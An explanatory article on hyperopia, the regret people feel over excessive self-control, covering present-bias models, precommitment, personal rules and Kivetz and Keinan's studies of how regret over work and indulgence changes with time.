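# Hyperopia and regret over excessive self-control

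## Self-control, present bias and the long-run planner

Self-control is the ability to act on a long-term aim when something more tempting is close at hand. Economists and psychologists have mostly studied one kind of failure, in which people eat, spend, smoke or put off work today and regret it tomorrow. Hyperopia, or excessive farsightedness, is the opposite failure, in which people choose work, thrift or abstinence so consistently that they come to regret their restraint. *Repenting Hyperopia*, by the marketing researchers Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan, opposes the view that people are shortsighted, yield to temptation and regret it, and so usually do better in the long run by choosing virtue over vice, work over leisure and saving over spending. That view is based on a precise theory, and much of the argument about hyperopia concerns the theory's assumptions.

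### Self-control conflicts

Richard Thaler, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2017, traces his work on self-control to a dinner party for fellow economics graduate students. In his Nobel lecture, published by Chicago Booth, he recalls that the guests ate half a large bowl of cashews while dinner was still cooking, so he hid the bowl in the pantry. The guests thanked him, then wondered why they were grateful. A basic axiom of economics holds that an extra option never hurts, because one can always turn it down.

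The guests had faced a self-control conflict, a choice between immediate pleasure with later drawbacks and immediate sacrifice with later benefits. Another handful of cashews would taste good but spoil dinner. Consumer researchers would call eating the handful a vice and leaving it alone a virtue. These terms are relative and carry no moral judgement, so the same cashews might be a virtue compared with a cigarette. The marketing researcher Klaus Wertenbroch proposed in 1998 that one option is a vice relative to another if a person prefers it for immediate consumption but prefers the other for later.

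The definition therefore requires a preference ranking that reverses over time, and researchers have often skipped that requirement. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019), in *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*, reviewed 291 experiments on self-control and food. In 95.9% of them, a tasty food stood for failure, a healthy food stood for success, or both. The researchers then asked 413 people about a Mr A, who ends a restaurant meal with either chocolate cake or fruit salad. Only 13.7% thought Mr A would see his choice as a failure of self-control, and even among those who read that he chose the cake, 61.5% said he would not. The scenario did not say Mr A was on a diet, and cake is a vice only for someone who will later wish they had chosen the fruit. In *Pleasure, Guilt and Regret in Consumption* (2016), the same researchers had argued that excess, rather than pleasure, makes something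 a vice, and that people can overdo work, running and prayer as well as pizza.

### Present bias

Ordinary economic models allow for impatience. Suppose each day of delay multiplies the value of a pleasure by a fixed factor δ (delta), slightly below 1, so that a pleasure k days away counts for δ^k of its full worth. Someone who discounts like this may prefer a small treat today to a larger one next month, but never changes their mind merely because time has passed. The economist Robert Strotz, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), showed that constant-rate discounting is the only kind of discounting with this property.

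People do not seem to behave that way. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suppose that in February virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on the morning of 1 April most people would put the work off. Their example appeals to experience, but Thaler had found the same pattern in 1981 by asking people to make hypothetical choices between payments. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2017), his subjects discounted much more steeply between the present and the near future than between two distant dates.

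O'Donoghue and Rabin call this present bias. Their formula, which goes back to the economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in 1968, adds a single number, β (beta), to the ordinary model:

value now = u(today) + β × [the sum, over k = 1, 2, 3 …, of δ^k × u(k days ahead)]

Here u is the satisfaction from a given day, δ measures ordinary patience, and β is an extra discount on every future day. When β equals 1, the formula reduces to constant discounting. When β is below 1, the person gives extra weight to immediate satisfaction and abandons earlier plans when the time comes to act on them.

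Suppose δ = 1, so there is no ordinary impatience, and β = 0.7. A person can have 10 units of satisfaction today or 12 tomorrow. Today's 10 counts in full, while tomorrow's 12 counts for only 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, so they take the 10. If the choice is instead between 10 in seven days and 12 in eight, both are multiplied by 0.7, giving 7 and 8.4, and the person plans to wait for the 12. A week later, the 10 is available immediately and counts in full, while the 12 still counts for 8.4. The person therefore abandons the plan and takes the 10, even though neither reward has changed.

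Impatience alone cannot produce this reversal. With β = 1 and δ = 0.8, a person also takes 10 today, since 12 tomorrow is worth only 9.6. But they make the same choice a week ahead, when the two amounts are worth about 2.10 and 2.01, so they never planned to wait for the 12.

O'Donoghue and Rabin define β as at most 1, which rules out by assumption the opposite error of giving the future too much weight. Strotz noted that error in a footnote. He wrote that if distant dates weighed more than near ones, a person would save for a planned expense and keep postponing it, resulting in "miserliness". But he thought a love of money for its own sake explained real misers better, and he did not pursue the idea.

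### Precommitment

People who know about their own present bias can plan around it. One way is to restrict their own later options, which Strotz called precommitment. His model was Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. Strotz's modern examples include Christmas clubs, which people joined to save money despite poor returns, and his own decision to take a nine-month salary in twelve instalments. In *Consumption Self-Control by Rationing Purchase Quantities of Virtue and Vice*, Wertenbroch describes smokers who knowingly give up a discount by buying single packs when they could easily afford cartons of ten.

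The economist Thomas Schelling also wrote about choice over time as a conflict between different selves. The psychologist George Ainslie found signs of precommitment even in pigeons, and described a form of it that people can use without any outside constraint. A person following what Ainslie calls a personal rule treats today's choice as a test case for all similar choices to come. Smoking one cigarette then threatens the whole effort to quit, which is a much stronger reason to refuse it than the harm of one cigarette.

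Strotz argued that people do not bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about the future. Tastes and opportunities change, so people will give something up to keep their options open.

People who foresee their own weak self-control can also lean too far towards duty. O'Donoghue and Rabin work through the case of a student with β = 0.5 who must write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on either of the full days. Writing it means missing televised sport worth 3, 8 or 13 respectively. Viewed in advance, Saturday is best, at 18 − 8 = 10, with Friday at 9 and Sunday at 5. But on Saturday the game counts in full and the paper only by half, so writing is worth 9 − 8 = 1 and waiting until Sunday is worth 0.5 × (18 − 13) = 2.5. The student would therefore wait. Foreseeing this on Friday, the student compares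 working at once (6 − 3 = 3) with ending up on Sunday (2.5), and gives up Friday night for a worse paper. Friday is still better than Sunday, so this is a sensible precaution and not yet hyperopia. But an observer who saw only the student working on Friday would probably blame excessive self-control rather than present bias.

### Planner and doer

Strotz described a conflict between a person's present self and future selves. Thaler and the economist Hersh Shefrin described a conflict between two parts of a person that exist at the same time. Their theory first appeared in a 1977 working paper, *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, and was published in 1981. In it, a shortsighted "doer" cares only about current pleasure, while a farsighted "planner" tries to maximize the sum of the doer's pleasures over a lifetime.

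Shefrin and Thaler borrowed the relationship between planner and doer from the economics of firms, with the planner as boss and the doer as employee. The planner can set rules, such as keeping the cashews in the pantry. When rules are impossible or too rigid, the planner has to get the doer to exert willpower, and Thaler says in his lecture that the only tool for this is something like guilt. Guilt works like a tax on consumption, reducing the pleasure of each bite.

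The theory predicts that a compulsory pension should raise people's total saving, because it spares them the effort of willpower and they do not fully offset it by saving less elsewhere. The Royal Swedish Academy cites a 2014 study by Raj Chetty and colleagues that supports this prediction. In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, Shefrin (2025) argues that the two-part model fits the evidence better than models in which a fully rational person plays a strategic game against their own future selves. He is defending his own model, but his review covers three decades of empirical work.

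The planner in this theory does not value restraint for its own sake. Every pleasure the doer forgoes is a loss to the planner too, unless it leads to a larger one later. A planner who made someone feel guilty about eating harmless cashews would be doing the job badly. In a real person, the long-run planner is just the standpoint from which they choose in advance and for their whole life, and someone choosing from that standpoint may add up the pleasures incorrectly.

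### Why the planner's ranking came to count as welfare

If a person ranks two options one way in advance and the other way on the day, an adviser or a government has to decide which ranking to respect. Strotz called the ethical issues "basically unanswered if not unanswerable", since a person over time is "an infinity of individuals" with competing claims. His practical rule was to trust a person to divide money between two future dates, such as 1960 and 1970, provided both are a couple of years away, and to worry about decisions that offer immediate satisfaction but leave the person worse off later.

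O'Donoghue and Rabin turned something like this rule into a method. They add a fictitious period 0, in which the person has nothing to decide and every real period still lies ahead. From there, β multiplies all the real periods equally and drops out of the comparison. They use the resulting ranking to measure the person's welfare. They reject, as too strong, a test that calls one outcome better only if the person would agree at every moment of their life, because disagreement at a single moment could block a judgement the person would support at virtually all others.

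Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer objected that the method protects "the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves", and Ariel Rubinstein asked why the first self should have this privilege. Caliendo and Findley (2014) quote both objections in *Commitment and Welfare* and reply with the example of a fruit tree. In every period but the last, the tree bears one fruit, worth 1 if the owner eats it at once and 2 if they let it ripen for one more period. With β = 0.4 the owner always eats it unripe, because 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 is less than 1. Over two periods, a binding promise to wait would leave the first-period self worse off. Over three periods, the promise replaces payoffs of 1, 1 and 0 with payoffs of 0, 2 and 2. Even the first-period self now gains, because 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 is more than 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and so do all the later selves. So when choices repeat often enough, every self can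 accept following the planner. The result assumes that ripe fruit really is twice as good as unripe fruit.

Policy proposals relied on the same idea. Rasmusen (2012) describes a common argument for taxing or banning vices, which is that they please people now but cause them greater unhappiness later. One model of cigarette taxes again uses the first self's utility as its measure of welfare. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a pension scheme called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree well before a pay rise to save part of it. Their contributions then increase with each further rise, up to a set maximum, unless they opt out. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommended "nudges", small changes to how choices are presented that are meant to improve people's long-run welfare "as judged by themselves".

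Computer scientists have since taken up the idea. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online platforms that infer what people want from what they click to a host who keeps refilling the potato chips because the guests keep eating them. They treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, but add that a wise host would not stop serving chips altogether.

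### Considered interests

A person's considered interests are what they would want for their own life if they were informed, calm and taking every period of it into account. The planner's ranking is often a good guide to these interests. For example, most smokers who plan to quit are presumably right to do so. But a plan can fail to meet any one of these conditions, even without present bias.

One reason a long-run plan can be wrong is poor information. Suppose an evening with friends would be worth 12 and an evening of work 10, but someone drawing up a schedule in January values the evening with friends at only 6. Even with β = 1 and no temptation, they will wrongly plan to work, because the formula takes the mistaken values of u as given. A helper who holds them to the schedule makes them worse off, and they do better than planned if they see their friends on impulse.

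The long-run planner may not be calm either. People make plans out of fear or guilt, and the personal rules Ainslie describes can make a harmless exception look like the start of a collapse. The planner may also fail to take every period into account. The years someone spends preparing for later are part of their life too, but a planner who always looks ahead can treat each of them as mere preparation.

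Philosophers have proposed other ways to decide which of two conflicting preferences is the true one. Vosgerau and colleagues mention Robert Nozick's suggestion that it is the preference a person holds most of the time, and Jon Elster's that it belongs to the self who can act strategically toward the other, for instance by precommitment. Neither test helps much here, because a lifelong workaholic prefers work most of the time, and the self who makes binding plans is almost by definition the planner, whether or not the plans are good.

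Pension defaults, budgeting tools and, more recently, AI assistants can each consistently favour the planner's long-run goals over present wants. If people erred only towards the present, this would seldom do them much harm. But if some people err in the other direction, by denying themselves too much, it might harm them.

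## What hyperopia is and how it differs from patience

A person is hyperopic if they repeatedly choose the virtue when their own considered interests favour the indulgence. The word is the medical term for long-sightedness. In *Self-Control for the Righteous*, the marketing researchers Kivetz and Simonson (2002) applied the idea to consumers who can easily justify each purchase of necessities such as groceries and medical care, but feel that they have too little fun in their lives as a whole. They did not think everyone is like this. Many people overspend on pleasures, and the same person may be unable to refuse a cigarette and unable to take a holiday.

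Hyperopia is an error by the person's own standard, so a friend's opinion that they should go out more is not enough to establish it. Missing one concert to work is not hyperopia, and neither is missing every concert for forty years if the person's considered interests favour working.

### Patience, thrift and savouring

Several harmless dispositions look like hyperopia, and the β formula helps to tell them apart. Suppose a concert is worth 12 to someone, and an evening of work would bring a benefit of 10 a few days later. A perfectly patient person, with β and δ both equal to 1, compares 12 with 10 and goes to the concert, whether they decide a month ahead or on the night. Patience means not discounting a benefit for arriving late, so it gives no reason to prefer a smaller benefit because it arrives late.

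Now suppose β is 1.3, a value that O'Donoghue and Rabin's definition excludes. A month ahead, both the concert and the benefit of working lie in the future, so β multiplies both. The concert is worth 1.3 × 12 = 15.6 and the work 1.3 × 10 = 13, so the person plans to go. On the night, the concert is no longer in the future and counts for only 12, while the benefit of working still is and counts for 13, so the person stays at their desk. This is present bias in reverse, and *Justification and Indulgence*, a paper by Kivetz and Yuhuang Zheng, describes hyperopia as "future-biased preferences".

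People who simply prefer thrift do not reverse their preferences in this way. Someone who values the results of their work at 14 will prefer work to the concert a month ahead, on the night and afterwards, so choosing work is not a mistake for them.

Savouring, or delaying a pleasure to enjoy looking forward to it, differs from both patience and hyperopia. A couple might get 12 units of pleasure from drinking a good bottle of wine, whether tonight or on their anniversary. If they wait, they get 3 more from the anticipation. A hyperopic couple also save the bottle, but when the anniversary comes they find a reason to keep it for a better occasion.

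A reversal is good evidence of hyperopia but is not part of the definition. People who undervalue evenings with friends may plan to work and then do so without wavering. If they keep doing this against their considered interests, they are also hyperopic, but an experiment designed to detect changes of mind will miss them.

### Precommitting to indulgence

People who know that they back out of pleasures have a reason to commit to them in advance, much as Odysseus had himself bound to resist temptation. Kivetz and Simonson cite the economist George Loewenstein's remark that many academics have to book expensive, non-refundable holidays to get away from their work. To see how common such behaviour is, the researchers asked travellers waiting for flights at a large airport which of two prizes they would want if they won a lottery.

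People chose between a luxury prize and cash of equal or greater value. Cash can buy the luxury or anything else, so taking the luxury means giving up the freedom to buy something else, and sometimes money too. Even so, 24 of 85 travellers (28%) chose a $50 bottle of wine over $55 in cash. Across 15 such choices, the median share who took the luxury was 24%.

Some of those people may have answered carelessly, so Kivetz and Simonson ran a comparison with a necessity. They divided 201 travellers into three groups:

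| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| $70 massage or facial, or $80 cash | 25% took the massage or facial |
| $70 grocery credit, or $80 cash | 9% took the groceries |
| $70 grocery credit, or $70 massage or facial | 63% took the groceries |

More people chose groceries than a massage when choosing directly between the two, yet more people gave up cash for the massage than for the groceries. Kivetz and Simonson's explanation is that people expect to spend cash on groceries anyway, so they don't need to commit to groceries in advance, but they may never get a massage unless they commit to it now. Careless answers would not produce this pattern, but convenience might, because people shop for food every week and would have to go to some trouble to arrange a massage.

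People's stated reasons count against that explanation. In a related study, 124 women made a hypothetical choice between an $80 spa treatment and $85 in cash, then explained their choice in writing. Of the 40 who chose the spa, 83% gave precommitment as their reason. One wrote, "If I took the cash, it would end up going into the rent." Nobody mentioned convenience, tax or the pleasure of looking forward to the treatment. People can invent reasons for a choice they have already made, but precommitment was also the most common reason in a study that asked for the explanation before the choice.

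Travellers were also more likely to choose a $1,300 cruise over $1,300 in cash when researchers first asked them to predict how they would use each prize. In that group, 24% took the cruise, compared with 14% of those who weren't asked. Most of the group making predictions expected to use the cash for bills, savings, education and the like.

If these people are hyperopic in the way the β example describes, they should find it easier to choose the luxury when it is further off. Kivetz and Simonson tested this with 247 women, about half of whom were entering a real lottery. The prizes were again the spa treatment and $85. In the real lottery, 18% of the women chose the spa when the draw was a week away, and 36% chose it when the draw was 14 weeks away. Among women who only imagined the lottery, the shares were 30% and 35%, a difference that could easily be chance. In three other hypothetical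 tests, more people also chose the luxury when the delay was longer, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The evidence for a reversal therefore comes largely from the real choices of 122 women. Each chose only once, so the figures show a difference between two groups, not individuals changing their minds. Kivetz and Simonson do report one change of mind, by a winner who had picked a $200 restaurant certificate over $200 in cash and later said that a plain cheque "would be GREAT!"

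### Extra weight on the future, or guilt at the moment of choice

A β above 1 describes the reversal but doesn't explain it. *Repenting Hyperopia* proposes that the cause is what it calls indulgence guilt, which people can escape by taking a broader view of their lives. In *Remedying Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz (2008) link the narrow view to choices that are close and the broad view to choices that are far away.

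In the concert example, suppose that β is 1 but that the person feels guilty about going out while there is work to do, which lowers the value of going by 3. A month ahead they do not feel this guilt or allow for it, so they compare 12 with 10 and plan to go. On the night they compare 12 − 3 = 9 with 10 and stay in. They make the same choices as the person with β = 1.3.

The two explanations make different predictions in other cases. Someone with β = 1.3 overrates every delayed benefit, so they would give up any benefit worth 10 today for one worth 8 tomorrow (1.3 × 8 = 10.4). People feel guilty only about pleasures that seem wasteful or undeserved, and the guilt should ease when they have an excuse, such as having worked hard for the treat.

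Kivetz and Simonson's results fit guilt better. A lottery winner would receive the massage or the grocery credit on the same date, so extra weight on the future does little to explain why most people preferred the groceries. In another hypothetical test, 180 travellers chose between a $2,900 trip to Europe and $3,000 as a prize, and the researchers varied only the odds of winning. The trip was chosen by 13% of travellers when the odds were one in 50 and by 36% when they were one in a million. The dates were the same in both groups, so β cannot account for the difference. Kivetz and Simonson think an unlikely prize seems less concrete, which makes it less painful to pass up the sensible option. Other researchers who found the same pattern attributed it to the pleasure of anticipation, so savouring may still play a part.

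If guilt is the cause, however, staying in is less clearly a mistake. Guilt that lasted all evening would reduce the concert's real value to 9, making work the better choice. The person errs only if the guilt lifts once the concert starts, or if they would decide on calm reflection that they had nothing to feel guilty about.

### Rigid personal rules

Restraint can also become excessive in people who started with too little of it. Ainslie's personal rules, in which each choice becomes a test case, work best when a person can easily tell whether they have kept them. A dieter can check a calorie limit every evening, but can hardly check a rule to eat whatever they will later be glad to have eaten. Ainslie argues that people may therefore follow the rule that is easier to enforce even if it serves them less well, particularly if they have a history of losing control.

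In an example from Jon Elster, someone wants cream cake but wishes they did not, because they are vain about their figure, and they also wish they were less vain. They may stick to a diet that serves their vanity even though, in their longest view, their figure should matter less. This can happen because "no cake" is an easier rule to follow than "no vanity".

In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) turned this idea into an economic model. They assume that people do not know how strong their will is. People find out during a craving but cannot accurately recall afterwards how the craving felt, so they judge their willpower by what they did. A lapse therefore does more than immediate harm, because someone who decides they are weak may not try to resist next time.

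Suppose someone has begun a demanding task, such as a long training run. They will carry on if

c/β ≤ (B − b) + δ × R

Here c is how unpleasant it is to carry on, which counts for more when β is low. B is the benefit of finishing, and b is the smaller benefit of stopping halfway. R is what the person would lose next time if stopping today destroyed their confidence in themselves, and δ is ordinary patience.

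A runner with a fever might have B = 10, b = 6 and c = 5. Even with no present bias (β = 1), stopping is better by 1, because it brings 6 while finishing brings 10 − 5 = 5. But if R = 2.5 and δ = 1, the right-hand side is 4 + 2.5 = 6.5, which is more than 5, so the runner carries on through the fever to prove that they are not the sort of person who gives up.

Whether a runner can make an exception depends on how they would interpret it. In the version of the model that produces compulsive behaviour, weak-willed people give in even on easy days, so stopping always looks a little like weakness. A runner with little confidence in their own will has to keep running. A more confident runner can settle into either of two habits. They can treat every lapse as proof of weakness, which forces them to run through fevers, or accept illness as an excuse, which lets them rest and keep their self-respect.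 They are better off with the second habit.

A strict ban on alcohol may be well worth some awkwardness at weddings for people whom it keeps from drinking on ordinary days. Self-control becomes compulsive when the restraint does more harm than good, and Bénabou and Tirole count the miser and the workaholic among such cases. Such a person seems to have a β above 1, but is acting out of fear that their β is too low.

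Some experimental evidence supports the model's central assumption, but not the step from useful rules to harmful ones. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 2001 experiment by Kirby and Guastello, who found people willing to take a smaller sum immediately rather than a larger one six days later. When told that the same free choice would come up four more times, a third of them chose to wait instead. Merely seeing the decision as one of a series seems to have made them more patient.

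### The distant view and the virtuous option

According to most theories of self-control, people should trust the choice they make in advance. The standard examples of such choices are dieting, studying and saving, so readers can easily mistake this advice for advice to choose virtue.

A student with β = 0.7 can go to the same concert, worth 12, or revise for a later benefit of 14. A month ahead, the student values revision at 9.8 and the concert at 8.4, and so plans to revise. On the night, the concert is worth 12 and revision still 9.8, so the student goes to the concert. The person with β = 1.3 plans to go to the concert but then stays in to work. An adviser who favours the choice each person made in advance will tell the student to revise and the other person to go to the concert. An adviser who always favours virtue over indulgence will tell both to work, which reinforces the second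 person's mistake.

The concert is also better in the second case by O'Donoghue and Rabin's measure of welfare, even though they devised it for present bias. The measure leaves out β, so it compares 12 with 10 and does not automatically rank work higher.

People sometimes take the same approach with their friends. In an unpublished study that Kivetz and Simonson describe, participants predicted which prize their best friend would choose and then chose one for that friend. They picked luxuries more often for the friend than for themselves, and many did so even though they predicted the friend would take the cash. One explained that the friend would like a massage but was "too cheap to buy it herself". The participants may have understood their friends' long-term interests, or they may just have found it easier to be frivolous with someone else's prize.

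Choices made well in advance can also be mistaken. Kivetz and Simonson explain the effect of delay with a theory by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope that people judge distant events by how desirable they are and near ones by how practical they are. On this theory, someone choosing a prize months ahead may forget that the rent will be due. The winner who swapped her dinner for a cheque may have been hyperopic, or she may have needed $200. People need information and calm as well as distance to judge their considered interests, and the lottery experiments varied only distance. Even in the real lottery with the 14-week wait, 64% of the women chose cash, and nothing suggests that most of them were wrong.

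### Whether hyperopia is too much self-control

*Repenting Hyperopia* describes hyperopia as "overcontrol", which suggests too much of a good thing. Vosgerau and colleagues reject the underlying idea that exercising self-control means giving up pleasure. They define a self-control failure as a choice that violates a person's more important long-term goal and that the person expects, when choosing, to regret. In their view, hyperopic people are tempted by frugality and need self-control to enjoy themselves.

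To test their definition, the researchers returned to Mr A and his dessert, this time telling 805 participants about his goals. When Mr A chose chocolate cake while trying to cut calories, and was sure he would regret it, 81.7% said he would see this as a failure of self-control. When he had no such worry, only 9.0% did. When he chose fruit salad despite having chronic heartburn and a doctor's advice to limit acidic fruit, 62.0% saw a failure, compared with 8.4% when he had no trouble with acidic food. The wording of the scenarios made the expected answers largely obvious. The researchers partly concede this in a footnote, but add that their argument is theoretical and does not depend on the result.

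They also ran an experiment in which 93 students at a Korean university made a real choice between a pen and a more valuable cinema voucher. For some students the voucher was valid on the Saturday before their exams, and for others on the Saturday after. Whether seeing a film was a lapse or a harmless treat could depend on the date. Students expected to regret choosing the voucher more if it was for the earlier date (4.57 against 3.18 on a seven-point scale), and fewer of them took it (53% against 82%).

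This account fits the person with β = 1.3 well. They planned to go to the concert but did not go, so they had too little self-control that evening. The account also gives outsiders a reason not to diagnose hyperopia in people just because they work hard, since an observer cannot identify a failure without knowing the person's goals.

The requirement of anticipated regret is harder to accept. Someone who skips yet another holiday for work may feel only responsible at the time. Vosgerau and colleagues themselves cite Keinan and Kivetz's finding that hyperopia diminishes when people are prompted to think about long-term regret, which suggests that such people do not usually have it in mind. By the strict definition, their choices would not be failures of self-control, but they could still be errors, because a choice can go against someone's considered interests without their noticing. Considered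 interests are therefore a better basis for defining hyperopia than anticipated regret.

*Response to Commentaries on Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure* (Scopelliti, Vosgerau and Huh, 2020) discusses two published commentaries. It credits Lamberton with drawing attention to "reflective self-control conflicts", in which people choose among ideals, social norms and moral values. Many hyperopic choices may be of this kind. A parent deciding whether to work on Saturday wants to be a good provider and also good company, and may not have decided which matters more, in which case it is unclear which goal the choice violates. Scopelliti and colleagues also agree with the other commentators, Mochon and Schwartz, that researchers should take more care that their experiments measure what they are meant to measure. The same applies to studies of hyperopia, where a preference for a massage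 over cash is evidence of hyperopia only if the person believes they would otherwise indulge too little.

### Hyperopia as a trait

Haws and Poynor (2008), in *Seize the Day! Encouraging Indulgence for the Hyperopic Consumer*, developed a questionnaire to measure hyperopia as a lasting difference between people, and found in three studies that it was distinct from high self-control. This suggests that hyperopia is not simply an excess of self-control. The finding makes sense if trait self-control is a general capacity to act on long-term goals. Those goals can include holidays, which a well-organized person may be good at taking. Haws and Poynor define hyperopia as an aversion to indulgence, which is broader than the definition used here because it includes people who dislike indulgence and are happy to live without it.

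Hyperopia also overlaps with being a tightwad, a term that *Tightwads and Spendthrifts* (Rick, Cryder and Loewenstein, 2008) uses for people who spend less than they would ideally like to. But hyperopia can involve time as well as money. Someone who pays for a gym membership, a tutor and a standing desk without discomfort may still be unable to take an afternoon off.

It is less clear whether circumstances can make people temporarily hyperopic. In a master's thesis in marketing, *The Interplay Between Scarcity Appeals and Hyperopia*, Gagné Jarry (2019) used Haws and Poynor's six-item scale and tried to induce hyperopia by reminding participants of indulgences they had passed up. Gagné Jarry also tested whether limited offers would give hyperopic people an excuse to treat themselves. The six studies had mixed results.

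Recent work on motives casts doubt on the idea that hyperopic people care too much about the future. In *A Motivational Approach to Hyperopia*, another master's thesis, Hietanen (2025) surveyed 439 Finnish university students and measured their future self-continuity, or how connected they felt to their future selves. The most hyperopic students tended to feel less connected, despite how much they sacrifice for their future selves. They also tended to have fragile self-esteem, which depended on things like grades and other people's approval.

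Hietanen concludes that hyperopic people deny themselves pleasures to protect their sense of worth, and distinguishes this from true farsightedness, which people do not later regret. Bénabou and Tirole's runner, who cannot stop without feeling like a failure, has a similar motive. But the survey measured only correlations, so causation could run either way. Fragile self-esteem may lead students to deny themselves pleasures, or having few pleasures may leave them with little besides grades and approval to base their self-esteem on.

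## How regret over restraint and indulgence changes with time

Hyperopia is a mistake by a person's own standard, so researchers can look for it by asking people whether they wish they had restrained themselves less. Kivetz and Keinan did this and found that people mostly regretted indulging soon after the choice, but were more likely to regret having been sensible years later.

The evidence comes from two articles and a working paper. *Repenting Hyperopia* appeared as a journal article in 2006, and the working paper is an earlier, longer version with seven studies. Keinan and Kivetz's 2008 article includes three of those studies and two new experiments on real shoppers.

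### Work and pleasure in hindsight

For one study in the working paper, the researchers asked 63 people at an airport and in city parks to recall a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. The researchers randomly assigned each person to recall a choice from either last week or at least five years ago, and one in which they had chosen either work or pleasure. Participants then rated how much they now regretted the choice, from 1 (no regret at all) to 7 (a lot of regret). Keinan and Kivetz repeated the study with 80 students for the 2008 article. Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009) credits a study of this design to the 2006 article.

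| Average regret | Choice made last week | Choice made at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers and park visitors who chose work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Travellers and park visitors who chose pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Students who chose work | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Students who chose pleasure | 2.8 | 2.2 |

In both samples, people who chose work regretted it more if the choice was old, and people who chose pleasure regretted it more if the choice was recent, although the difference for students who chose pleasure could easily be due to chance. No group's average regret was very strong, and even the highest, 3.4, is below the middle of the scale. The students also described how they felt about their choice, and two judges scored the descriptions from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Students who had chosen work the previous week averaged 1.6. Those who had chosen it at least five years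 earlier felt less positive, but their average was still above zero, at 0.6.

Each group had only about 16 to 20 people, and the researchers compared different people rather than following the same ones for five years. Memory alone might also produce the pattern. People thinking back over last week may recall an ordinary evening of answering emails, while people thinking back five years have forgotten such evenings and are more likely to recall working through a friend's wedding. The old pleasures they remember will also tend to be the ones that were worth having. The old choices may therefore have involved bigger pleasures than the recent ones, so the pattern could appear even if nobody's regret about any particular choice changed.

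A study of winter breaks in the 2006 article largely avoids this problem because everyone judged the same kind of event. A week after the break ended, 69 students thought about either that break or the previous year's. They rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with three statements that they should have enjoyed themselves, travelled or spent more, and three that they should have studied, worked or saved more. Subtracting the average for the second set from the average for the first gave −0.5 for the recent break and 0.7 for the previous year's. On balance, students who thought about the recent break wished they had been more sensible, while those who thought about the previous year's wished they had had more fun.

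The students also rated their regret on a scale from 1 (too little self-control) to 7 (too much). They averaged 3.6 for the recent break and 4.2 for the earlier one, which is close to the neutral point of 4. Twenty-four alumni at a reunion answered the same questions about their winter breaks 40 years earlier and averaged 5.2.

These results are harder to explain by selective memory, but students know more about the effects of last year's break than of last week's. A week after a break, they may still have exams ahead and not know how their idleness will affect their grades. A year later the exams are over, and most of them have probably passed. They may regret not studying less simply because they now know it would have done little harm. The alumni had known for decades how their studies turned out, and people whose careers went well may be keener to attend reunions, so studying a little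 less might indeed have done them no harm.

### Fading guilt and lasting feelings of missing out

*Repenting Hyperopia* attributes the change in regret to guilt about indulging, which fades, and a feeling of missing out, which grows. The guilt is strong at first because people apply everyday rules about thrift and duty when making a single decision, but those rules seem less important as the occasion recedes. The feeling of missing out starts weaker because any one refusal looks harmless. A person who gives up this summer's holiday can still imagine taking one next year. They notice only later how many holidays they have given up, or that some opportunities never returned.

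The travellers and park visitors also rated their guilt and their feelings of missing out. Those who had chosen pleasure reported guilt of 3.4 out of 7 if the choice was from last week and 1.7 if it was at least five years old. Those who had chosen work reported feelings of missing out of 2.9 for last week's choices and 4.3 for the older ones. Columbia Business School's *Let Them Eat Cake* (2007) describes another study from the 2006 article, in which people imagined having chosen a chocolate cake over a fruit salad. They mentioned guilt more often when they imagined looking back the next day than ten years later.

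The evidence that guilt fades is stronger than the evidence that feelings of missing out grow. In one set of tests in the working paper, participants read about other people's choices. In one story, Dan worked on the Fourth of July for triple pay, while Ben celebrated with family and friends. Readers expected Ben to feel fairly guilty a day later (4.4) but hardly at all after 20 years (1.7). They expected Dan's feelings of missing out to stay about the same (3.5 and 3.1). Readers of a similar story about desserts expected the same pattern. In a third story, about a cheap and an expensive cruise, neither feeling changed significantly. Feelings of missing out may therefore come to outweigh guilt mainly because guilt fades.

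When the researchers statistically controlled for these feelings, most of the effect of time on regret disappeared. That fits their explanation, but participants rated their guilt and feelings of missing out just after rating their regret, and may have wanted their answers to agree. A different test in the 2006 article is more persuasive. As Keinan and Kivetz summarize it, people showed the reversal when prompted to respond emotionally to a dilemma, but showed it less when prompted to think about it analytically. This suggests that emotion drives the change, and that long-run regret weakens when people reason coolly, which bears on whether they should heed it.

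### Anticipating regret

People can also anticipate regret over a choice they have not yet made. In the working paper, 119 train travellers considered a choice between a chocolate cake and a fruit salad. When asked which they would regret more the next day, 27% said the fruit salad, compared with 78% when asked about five years later. Other travellers imagined having already made the choice, and the results were similar, with 33% for yesterday and 70% for five years ago. When the question gave no date, only 24% said the fruit salad, so people seem to think about the near future unless prompted to look further ahead.

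The study shows that a comparison of regrets can reveal very little. Participants had to say which choice they would regret more, even if they expected to regret neither, and almost nobody will remember a dessert after five years. Their answers also measure what people believe about regret, which may come from popular wisdom. Keinan and Kivetz quote the saying that nobody on their deathbed wishes they had spent more time at the office.

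The 2008 article tests whether such beliefs change what people choose. In its first study, train travellers read about two people, one of whom took a holiday while the other worked for extra income. Among travellers who read that the choice was made 20 years ago, 72% thought the worker would feel more regret, compared with 43% of those who read that it was made yesterday. When the travellers were then asked what they would choose themselves, 63% of those who had read about the old choice picked the holiday, compared with 40% of those who had read about the recent one and 38% of a group who had read nothing.

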